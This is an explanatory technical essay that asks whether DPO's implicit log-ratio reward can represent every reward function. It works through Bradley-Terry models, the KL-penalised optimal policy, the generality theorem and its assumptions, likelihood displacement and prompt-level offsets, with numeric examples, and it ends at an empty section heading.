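# Whether the log-ratio reward in Direct Preference Optimization can represent every reward function

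## Background: learning from preferences with and without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to an older two-stage procedure, in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO instead computes the score from the language model itself. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before this training began.

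A separate reward model can in principle assign any score to any answer. DPO's log-ratio reward may not be able to, because probabilities must sum to one. If it can't, DPO is unable to represent some reward functions that the older procedure can. The question still matters because developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on learning from preferences, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 as recent examples, but considers DPO a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

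### Prompts, responses, policies and rewards

A language model takes a prompt, x, which is text from a user, and generates a response, y, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring what they do, this distribution is called a policy, written π(y | x). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats language models as policies in this sense.

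A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to each pair of prompt x and response y, with higher numbers for better responses. For some tasks, a programmer can write this function down. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so developers estimate one from human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks, comparisons between responses were almost as useful as scores. A comparison only shows which response a person chose, so estimating rewards from comparisons requires an assumption about how rewards relate to choices.

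### From choices to scores

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A reward difference of 1 means that the better response wins about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. Put another way, the reward difference is the log-odds of the preference.

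Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts. One of the many ways to derive the model is to assume that odds multiply. For example, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. If this rule holds for every triple, the Bradley-Terry formula follows.

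The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores as identifiable only up to an additive constant. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. This constant is a prompt-level offset, and much of what follows depends on it.

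When people rank several responses instead of choosing between two, the corresponding assumption is the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r), sets it aside, and picks again from the rest. For three responses with rewards a, b and c, the probability of ranking them in that order is

exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)] × exp(b) / [exp(b) + exp(c)].

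With two responses, the Plackett-Luce model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces the name to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom of choice, under which the odds between two items do not depend on which other items are available, and to Robin Plackett's 1975 derivation. An offset added to the reward of every response cancels here too, because exp(offset) multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction.

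### Training in two stages

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this idea to deep learning. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers treated the reward as a hidden factor that explained these choices. The version for language models starts with a model already trained on example answers, which serves as the fixed reference policy, π_ref.

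The first stage fits an explicit reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. For each recorded comparison, write y_w for the response that the person preferred and y_l for the other. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the average over the data of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is large when the network scores the rejected response higher and shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score pulls ahead. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, minimising this loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

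*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, producing up to 36 pairs per prompt. This stage used about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Because shifting the reward doesn't change the loss, the researchers set the zero point by hand so that the human-written example answers scored zero on average.

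The second stage trains the language model against those scores. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of a response that the policy itself generates. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy behind. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are equal:

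KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with the sum running over all responses y.

Beta is a positive number that sets the relative weight of the two terms. The larger it is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

Without the penalty, training would push the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. The clearest evidence is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where moderate optimisation against the reward model made summaries better, further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues gave two more reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the responses, and in their experiments on writing style it was part of the task, because people judged only the style and the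 researchers relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In practice, trainers apply the penalty by subtracting β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] from the score of each response the policy generates. The log-ratio that DPO uses as a reward therefore already appeared in the older method as a penalty.

### The DPO loss

DPO turns that cost into the reward. It defines the log-ratio reward, also called the implicit reward, as

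r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

and puts it where the explicit reward model's score used to stand. The loss on one comparison becomes

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

The justification relies on a closed-form formula for the policy that solves the second stage. The loss's effect on a single pair is simple enough to understand without this formula.

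When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so both ratios are 1, both log-ratio rewards are 0, and the predicted chance that the person prefers y_w is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, the two ratios differ by a factor of 4, whose logarithm is about 1.39. With beta at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the reward difference is 0.14 and the predicted chance rises to only about 53%. To reach 73%, the ratios must differ by a factor of exp(10), or roughly 22,000. If y_w is a hundred tokens long and the probability of y_l doesn't change, this takes a rise of about 10% in the probability of each token in y_w. With beta at 1, the ratios need to differ by a factor of only 2.7 to reach 73%.

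Each training step pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, in proportion to σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), the probability that the current log-ratio reward assigns to the wrong choice. This weight starts at one half. It falls to about 5% when the preferred response's reward is higher by 3 and rises to about 95% when it is lower by 3, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly soon have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder method without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

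The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Halving the probability of y_w while cutting that of y_l to an eighth therefore gives the same factor of 4, and the same loss, as the doubling and halving above. This matters in practice. Lambert points to a training run of a small Olmo model in which the gap widened even as the probability of the preferred responses could drift down.

### What "general" could mean

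Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO fit the same Bradley-Terry loss to the same comparisons. The first stage of RLHF searches over reward functions, whereas DPO searches over policies, each of which has exactly one log-ratio reward. If no policy expressed a certain reward or an equivalent one, DPO could not learn it from any amount of data. Rafailov and colleagues say this does not happen, writing that their form of the reward "does not constrain the class of learned reward models" and that the method works without "loss of generality". These statements can be read as at least four different claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

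The claim that the log-ratio reward can represent every reward function is false if read literally, because some reward functions are not the log-ratio reward of any policy. One example is a reward of 5 for every response to a prompt. A policy with that log-ratio reward would have to make every response more probable than the reference policy does, and the probabilities would then sum to more than one.

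A weaker claim is that the log-ratio reward can represent at least one member of every equivalence class of reward functions, where two functions are equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, all members of a class predict the same choices, so a method that learns from choices loses nothing by representing only one of them. For example, a reward of 5 for every response is equivalent to a reward of 0 for every response, which the log-ratio gives when the policy is identical to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues offer a theorem for this weaker claim, and their phrases are worth taking seriously when read in this sense.

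A theorem about the set of all policies may not hold for the smaller set that a neural network can express. A language model has far more possible responses than parameters, so it cannot set the probability of each response separately. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) argue that the log-ratio rewards such a model can express make up only a small subset of all reward functions. An explicit reward model is also a finite network, so it cannot represent every reward function either. In practice, the comparison that matters is between two limited sets of reward functions, and there is no reason to expect both to leave out the same ones.

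The Bradley-Terry model prevents both DPO and the older method from capturing every pattern of human preference, so the claim fails on its most ambitious reading. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 separate preference probabilities among n items, but the model has only n − 1 free scores with which to match them. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 scores. The model may still work in practice, since Bradley (1982) reported in *Paired Comparisons* that it had usually fitted well in long experience with food and consumer tests.

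Bradley's chapter also gives an example of how a single set of scores can mislead. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. When the two judges' choices were pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which matched neither judge's preferences. Bradley's test on the pooled choices found no sign that the diets differed, though it did find that the judges disagreed. Preference data for language models pool the choices of many more people, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO has the same problem, because replacing an explicit reward with an implicit one does not settle whose preferences should count.

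## How a reward becomes a policy and how the policy gives the reward back

The DPO loss is derived from a formula that gives the optimal policy for the second stage of RLHF under any reward function. Solving this formula for the reward gives the log-ratio reward plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. The formula predates DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit several earlier works for it, including a 2007 paper on robot control.

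### From reward to policy

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and beta is 1. Staying at the reference policy incurs no penalty and earns an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. Always answering B earns 2, but the penalty is log(1/0.3) = 1.204, which leaves 0.796. The best policy gives B the highest probability but still gives A and C some.

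To find it, write the objective for one prompt as a single sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) {r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]}.

The reward r(x, y) is the same number as β log exp(r(x, y) / β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log {π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)]}.

This would be minus beta times a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution. It usually isn't, because its values need not sum to one. Their sum is the normaliser,

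Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Now replace the square brackets with Z(x) π*(y | x) and split the logarithm in two. Since Z(x) is the same for every response, it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The choice of policy affects only the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*/π gives −KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π log(π*/π) ≤ Σ (π* − π) = 0. The unique best policy is therefore π*, which scores β log Z(x). This requires that every response has a positive reference probability, that Z(x) is finite, and that the policy can be any distribution over responses.

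In the example, the reweighted probabilities are 0.5 × e = 1.359, 0.3 × e² = 2.217 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. They sum to Z = 3.776, and dividing each by Z gives the policy (0.360, 0.587, 0.053). This policy scores log 3.776 = 1.329, compared with 1.1 for the reference policy and 0.796 for always answering B.

Setting beta to 0.5 doubles each reward in the exponent. Z rises to 20.274, and B's probability is about four fifths.

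| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Log-ratio reward, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Log-ratio reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.360 | −0.329 | 0.182 | −0.505 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.587 | 0.671 | 0.808 | 0.495 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.053 | −1.329 | 0.010 | −1.505 |

At a beta of 0.1, B would have more than 99.99% of the probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a small beta reduces the variety of responses and can make training unstable or prone to exploiting errors in the reward.

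### From policy back to reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the log-ratio reward of the best policy, and the second is an offset that depends only on the prompt. With beta at 1, the log-ratio rewards of A, B and C are −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329, and adding the offset of 1.329 restores the original rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With beta at 0.5, the offset is 0.5 × log 20.274 = 1.505, and adding it to the log-ratio rewards for that beta also restores the original rewards. In both sets of log-ratio rewards, B is ahead of A by 1 and A is ahead of C by 1, as in the original rewards.

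Someone who knew only the two policies and β could work out these gaps but not the offset. Raising every reward by 10 would multiply Z by exp(10/β), and dividing by Z would still produce the same policy. When the reward is known, the offset is the optimal value of the KL-penalised problem, as Dai and Du (2026) note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. In this example, it is the 1.329 that the best policy scored earlier.

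Computing the offset for a language model is hard because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) note that Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, which suggests estimating it by sampling, but they show why this rarely works. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples, because the average of exp(10r) depends almost entirely on responses with rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which no realistic sample contains.

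DPO avoids the problem because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the formula for each reward turns the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ into

σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] + β log Z(x) − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] − β log Z(x)),

and the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. In the example, the rewards predict that people choose B over A with probability σ(2 − 1) = 73%, and the log-ratio rewards predict σ(0.671 + 0.329), which is the same. The offset cancels from the Plackett-Luce model for rankings too.

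So far π* has been the best policy for a known reward. In preference learning the reward is unknown, so DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, π, and adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The DPO loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability.

Every policy is the best policy for its own log-ratio reward. Substituting r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) into the formula for π* turns the exponential into π/π_ref. Multiplying by π_ref leaves π, and the sum Z is 1, so π* = π. Fitting the reward therefore also finds its best policy, and no second stage is needed.

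The cancellation requires two responses to the same prompt. With a single scored response, such as a program graded by the share of tests it passes, β log Z(x) stays in the equation. Matrenok and colleagues solve this by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. When rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z equals β(exp(1/β) − 1) whatever the original rewards were. On LeetCode problems, their model passed 32.7% of tests on average, against 30.2% for one trained with DPO. The gain is small given error margins of 1.0 and 1.4 points, but it suggests that turning absolute scores into comparisons discards useful information.

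### Which rewards are log-ratios

The rewards 1, 2 and 0 are not themselves the log-ratio reward of any policy, at either value of beta. A simple test identifies the rewards that are. Suppose r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for some policy π. Then π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) = π(y | x), and since a policy's probabilities add up to one,

Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) = 1 for every prompt x.

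Conversely, if a finite reward passes this test, the terms of the sum are positive and add up to one, so they form a policy, and the reward is that policy's log-ratio. The log-ratio rewards are therefore exactly the rewards for which Z(x) = 1 at every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues present this condition as the way DPO selects one reward from each equivalence class. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in a class produces the selected one, which is how 1, 2 and 0 became −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329.

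Whether a reward passes the test depends on beta and the reference policy as well as the reward itself. The values −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329 pass at a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.5, the sum of exp(reward/beta) weighted by the reference policy is 1.422 instead of 1, so no policy has these values as its log-ratio reward at that beta.

One consequence is an upper limit on the reward of each response. No term in a sum of positive terms that equals 1 can be larger than 1, so

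r(x, y) ≤ −β log π_ref(y | x).

The log-ratio reward for y reaches its upper limit only when the policy gives y all the probability. With beta at 1, the limits for A, B and C are 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609, and the original rewards of A and B exceed their limits. There is no lower limit, since a policy can give a response an arbitrarily small probability.

The upper limit on the log-ratio reward is lowest for responses to which the reference policy assigns high probability. Suppose it assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.9 as the answer to some question, and beta is 0.1. The log-ratio reward of "Yes" then cannot exceed 0.011. If people prefer "Yes" to a rival answer 95% of the time, the two rewards must differ by about 3. Nearly all of that gap has to come from lowering the rival's reward, which means reducing its probability to roughly a ten-trillionth of what it was. The limit hardly matters for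 long responses. At the same beta, a response of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half, can have a log-ratio reward of up to 6.9.

The condition also restricts the signs of the rewards at each prompt. They can't all be positive, because every exponential would then exceed 1 and so would the weighted sum, and they can't all be negative, because the sum would then be less than 1. A log-ratio reward is therefore either zero for every response, which happens when the policy equals the reference policy, or positive for some responses and negative for others. This rules out every nonzero constant reward, including the earlier example of 5 for every response.

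Averaging over responses drawn from the reference policy gives a sharper result:

Σ π_ref(y | x) β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the log-ratio reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), by the definition of KL divergence. Since a KL divergence is never negative, this average is never positive, and it is zero only if the policy has not changed. In the example with β = 1, the average is 0.5 × (−0.329) + 0.3 × 0.671 + 0.2 × (−1.329) = −0.229. Its size, 0.229, is also the gap between the reference policy's score of 1.1 and the best possible score of 1.329. If the responses come from the new policy instead, the average is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is +0.205 here. After DPO training, the log-ratio reward is therefore positive on average for the model's own responses and negative on average for the reference model's, whether or not training has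 improved the model.

### Why likelihoods fall during training

This average helps explain why DPO training often makes preferred responses less probable, along with rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement", and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it in a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue that some fall in log-ratio rewards is inevitable. These rewards start at zero, and once the policy has changed, their average over responses sampled from the reference policy must be negative. The rewards of preferred responses could still rise if those of other responses fell by more. But developers often build the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses in the same dataset. To the extent that fine-tuning succeeds, the preferred responses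 are typical samples from the reference policy, so their average reward must fall too.

An experiment in the same paper fits this account. The researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned it first, the log-ratio rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined. When they skipped that step, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

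The three-response example shows that a preferred response can lose probability even when training works perfectly. People choose A over C 73% of the time, yet the best policy cuts A from 0.5 to 0.360 because B is better than A. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), and it can be preferred to another response without meeting that threshold. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a matching rule for a single training step, which is that a response's likelihood rises when it wins more often than the current policy implies. The starting policy implies 50% for every pair. If the pairs of different responses come from the reference policy, A is compared with B more often than with C and wins only about 45% of its comparisons, so its likelihood falls from the first step.

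With the quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, we can calculate what share of responses should lose probability. When beta is 0.1, their formula gives Z ≈ 2,203 and an offset of 0.77. The best policy therefore lowers the probability of every response below the 77th percentile of the reference policy's output and raises the probability of the top 23%, with the very best responses becoming about ten times as likely. In a dataset of ordinary reference responses, many of the preferred responses would therefore need to become less probable.

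The falls seen in practice can still be harmful. The identity for the average holds for any policy that differs from the reference policy, including one that produces gibberish, so a negative average doesn't show that training succeeded. The identity also doesn't limit how far the probabilities of preferred responses can fall. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that had become less probable after the first pass, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three. The model also got worse over the same period, with GPT-4 preferring its summaries to those of the original model 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

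Pipano and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on responses missing from the data. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose the data compare A with C and never include B. Under the full KL penalty, the best policy is still (0.360, 0.587, 0.053). If the penalty covers only A and C, moving probability to B is not penalized, and the best policy becomes (0.068, 0.922, 0.010). A's log-ratio reward is higher than C's by 1 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same. The loss is also the same for (0.610, 0.300, 0.090), where A gains probability and B keeps its probability under the reference policy.

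In the example, B is the best response, so moving probability to it does some good. In a real model, the probability may go to something worse. *Unintentional Unalignment* gives an example in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it much more likely to answer "Yes". For the objective with the restricted penalty, Pipano and colleagues show that if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best policy cuts the probability of every response in the data to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference value. Training may not reach that policy, but the result shows that the DPO loss alone is not enough to determine whether a policy solves the original KL-penalised problem or has moved most of its probability to responses nobody judged.

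## What the generality theorem proves and what it leaves out

The inversion formula turns a reward into a log-ratio reward by subtracting β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues use this step to prove a general theorem about classes of reward functions rather than individual ones. The proof needs two conditions that they leave out of the theorem's statement.

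### Two lemmas and their converses

Rafailov and colleagues first prove two lemmas about equivalent rewards, which differ only by a prompt-level offset, f(x).

Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities (Lemma 1) and the same optimal policy (Lemma 2). The offset between them cancels in the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce formulas, and also in the formula for π*, where dividing by Z(x) removes it.

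Lemma 2 also has a proof that doesn't use the formula. The probabilities in a policy add up to one, so adding f(x) to the reward raises every policy's expected reward at x by exactly f(x). The KL penalty doesn't change, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. This argument holds even if the search covers only the policies that a particular network can express.

The lemmas say that equivalence is enough for equal preferences and equal policies. It is also necessary. Suppose r and r′ give the same Bradley-Terry probability for every pair of responses to x. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities mean equal gaps:

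r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂).

Rearranging shows that r − r′ has the same value at y₁ as at y₂. Since this holds for every pair of responses, the difference depends only on the prompt.

Suppose r and r′ have the same optimal policy under the same β and reference policy. If we write each reward with the inversion formula and subtract, the identical log-ratio terms cancel, leaving r − r′ = β log Z_r(x) − β log Z_r′(x), which again depends only on the prompt. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states a similar converse for inferring rewards from observed behaviour.

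Two rewards therefore predict the same preferences exactly when they have the same optimal policy. DPO depends on this equivalence. With other kinds of data, two rewards can predict the same data but have different optimal policies, or the reverse. For example, judges who always choose the response with the higher reward would make the same choices under rewards of 0, 1 and 2 as under rewards of 0, 1 and 20. The optimal policies for these rewards are very different, so the judges' choices would not determine which policy to train.

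Judges who compared responses to different prompts would cause the opposite problem, because their choices would depend on prompt-specific reward offsets that don't affect the optimal policy. This case is realistic, since Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for such comparisons in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* and find no inherent advantage in restricting each comparison to a single prompt.

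The exact shape of the logistic curve matters less. Sun and colleagues also describe a model with Gaussian annotator errors, where the probability of a preference follows the cumulative normal curve. That curve also strictly increases with the reward gap, so Lemma 1 and its converse still hold.

### One log-ratio reward in every class

Theorem 1 states that every equivalence class contains a log-ratio reward. To prove it, take any reward r in the class and apply the map

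T(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so T(r) is in the same class as r. By the inversion formula, T(r) is also the log-ratio reward of the optimal policy for r. Rafailov and colleagues call T a projection. It sends every member of a class to the same log-ratio reward, and applying it again changes nothing because that reward's normaliser is already 1.

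Each class also contains only one log-ratio reward (Proposition 1). Suppose the log-ratio rewards of two policies, π and π′, differ by f(x). Then π′(y | x) = π(y | x) exp(f(x) / β). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x) / β), so f(x) = 0 and the policies are identical.

Both results follow from the normaliser Z(x). Adding a number c to every reward at a prompt multiplies Z(x) by exp(c / β). This factor takes every positive value exactly once as c varies, so exactly one c makes Z(x) equal 1. The rewards with Z(x) = 1 are the log-ratio rewards.

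There are other ways to choose one reward from each class. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, makes the scores add up to zero, which turns the earlier rewards of 1, 2 and 0 into 0, 1 and −1. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves a version of the theorem without a reference policy, in which the reward is a constant times log π(y | x). If the constant is 1, the same rewards become −1.408, −0.408 and −2.408. All these choices preserve the gaps between the rewards. The advantage of the log-ratio reward is that the optimal policy is π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), which can be computed without summing over responses.

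Identifying this reward requires the reward gaps between all the responses to a prompt, but a preference dataset often has only two responses per prompt. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, point out that the DPO loss has no term for the normaliser. They add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, close to its value under the reference policy. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of response quality, and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

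The penalty may be a useful safeguard, but it doesn't generally lead to the policy in the theorem. In the earlier example, the optimal policy lowers the combined probability of A and C from 0.7 to 0.413 because B is better than both. If the data contained only A and C, the penalty would discourage that reduction.

### Four assumptions

Rafailov and colleagues state Theorem 1 "under mild assumptions" in the main text. Their appendix specifies two assumptions, that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and that beta is positive. The log-ratio would be undefined if a reference probability were zero, as would the exponent r/β if beta were zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) also requires the trained policy to give every response a positive probability. Otherwise, some log-ratio rewards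 would be minus infinity.

The proof also requires Z(x) to be finite. It is finite when there are finitely many possible responses, as when a system limits their length. It is also finite when no reward exceeds some number M, because Z(x) is then at most exp(M / β). Matrenok and colleagues note that an upper limit on rewards is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the rewards of reference responses follow a standard normal distribution, they have no upper limit, but Z(x) is still finite and equals exp(1 / (2β²)).

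The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many responses. For example, if the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, response n could have reference probability 1/2ⁿ and reward n. With beta at 1, the terms of Z(x) are (e/2)ⁿ, which keep growing, so the sum is infinite. Adding an offset to the reward multiplies every term by the same positive number, so the sum stays infinite and no member of the class is a log-ratio reward. With beta at 2, each term is about 0.824 times the previous one, Z(x) is about 4.69, and the theorem applies to the same reward function. The version without a reference policy fails more easily, because with infinitely many responses its normaliser is infinite even if every reward is zero.

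Finally, the proof assumes that the trained model can represent the optimal policy, which is the least plausible of the four assumptions for a real language model. When Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula for π*, they mention "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that any distribution over responses is allowed. They don't repeat this condition in Theorem 1, which refers only to "some model". *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the available policies include the optimal one for every bounded reward function, and notes that even the derivation of the DPO loss needs this.

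### What the lost offset contained

Theorem 1 is about "all reward classes". The "loss of generality" phrase quoted earlier is broader, as is Rafailov and colleagues' statement that "we do not lose any generality in our reward model".

Under the four assumptions, these phrases are accurate about the policies one can learn by comparing responses to the same prompt. They are too strong about reward functions, because only one member of each class is a log-ratio reward. After Lemma 2, *Direct Preference Optimization* explains that any member of the right class is enough to find the optimal policy. That is a good reason to ignore the differences within a class if the reward is used only to train a policy. But the paper's subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a reward model", and developers also use reward models to filter data, monitor systems and compare results.

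Suppose a tax question has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 2, a geography question has two with rewards of 5 and 6, and a recipe request has two with rewards of 0 and 2. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, and beta is 1.

| Prompt | Rewards | Offset, β log Z(x) | Log-ratio rewards | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 1, 2 | 1.620 | −0.620, 0.380 | 0.269, 0.731 |
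| Geography question | 5, 6 | 5.620 | −0.620, 0.380 | 0.269, 0.731 |
| Recipe request | 0, 2 | 1.434 | −1.434, 0.566 | 0.119, 0.881 |

The log-ratio reward measures how a response compares with the reference policy's other responses to the same prompt. The tax and geography questions therefore have identical log-ratio rewards, although both geography answers are much better than both tax answers. The log-ratio reward can even rank a worse response to one prompt above a better response to another. The better recipe has a reward of 2 and a log-ratio reward of 0.566, while the better geography answer has a reward of 6 and a log-ratio reward of 0.380. The recipe's log-ratio reward is higher because the gap in reward between the two recipes is larger than the gap between the two geography answers.

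A developer who sorted a whole dataset by log-ratio reward and kept the top tenth could therefore keep the wrong responses. Blocking every response below a fixed score has the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a score from any Bradley-Terry reward model is not a probability that the response is correct, and that uses such as safety gating need a separate calibration step.

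That warning also applies to explicit reward models. By Lemma 1, comparisons between responses to the same prompt carry no information about offsets. An explicit reward model trained on them still outputs an offset for each prompt, but that offset comes from the network's design and training process, not from what people chose. Rafailov and colleagues also report that earlier developers shifted rewards to average zero at every prompt, which deliberately discards the offset. So with this kind of data, DPO loses little that the two-stage method would have had.

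The two methods differ when other data contain information about offsets. Suppose people compare the worse geography answer (reward 5) with the better tax answer (reward 2). Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer the geography answer 95% of the time. An explicit reward model can learn this preference. The log-ratio rewards in the table predict 27%, and no policy can correct this without getting the preferences within each prompt wrong.

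The offset doesn't affect the choice among several responses to one prompt, since it is the same for all of them. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models, notes that Z(x) can be ignored in this case. The offset can still affect how easily a training method finds the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, leaving out the normalising term can make training unstable, so developers often subtract an estimated baseline. The log-ratio reward does not need a baseline.

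### Learning from ratings

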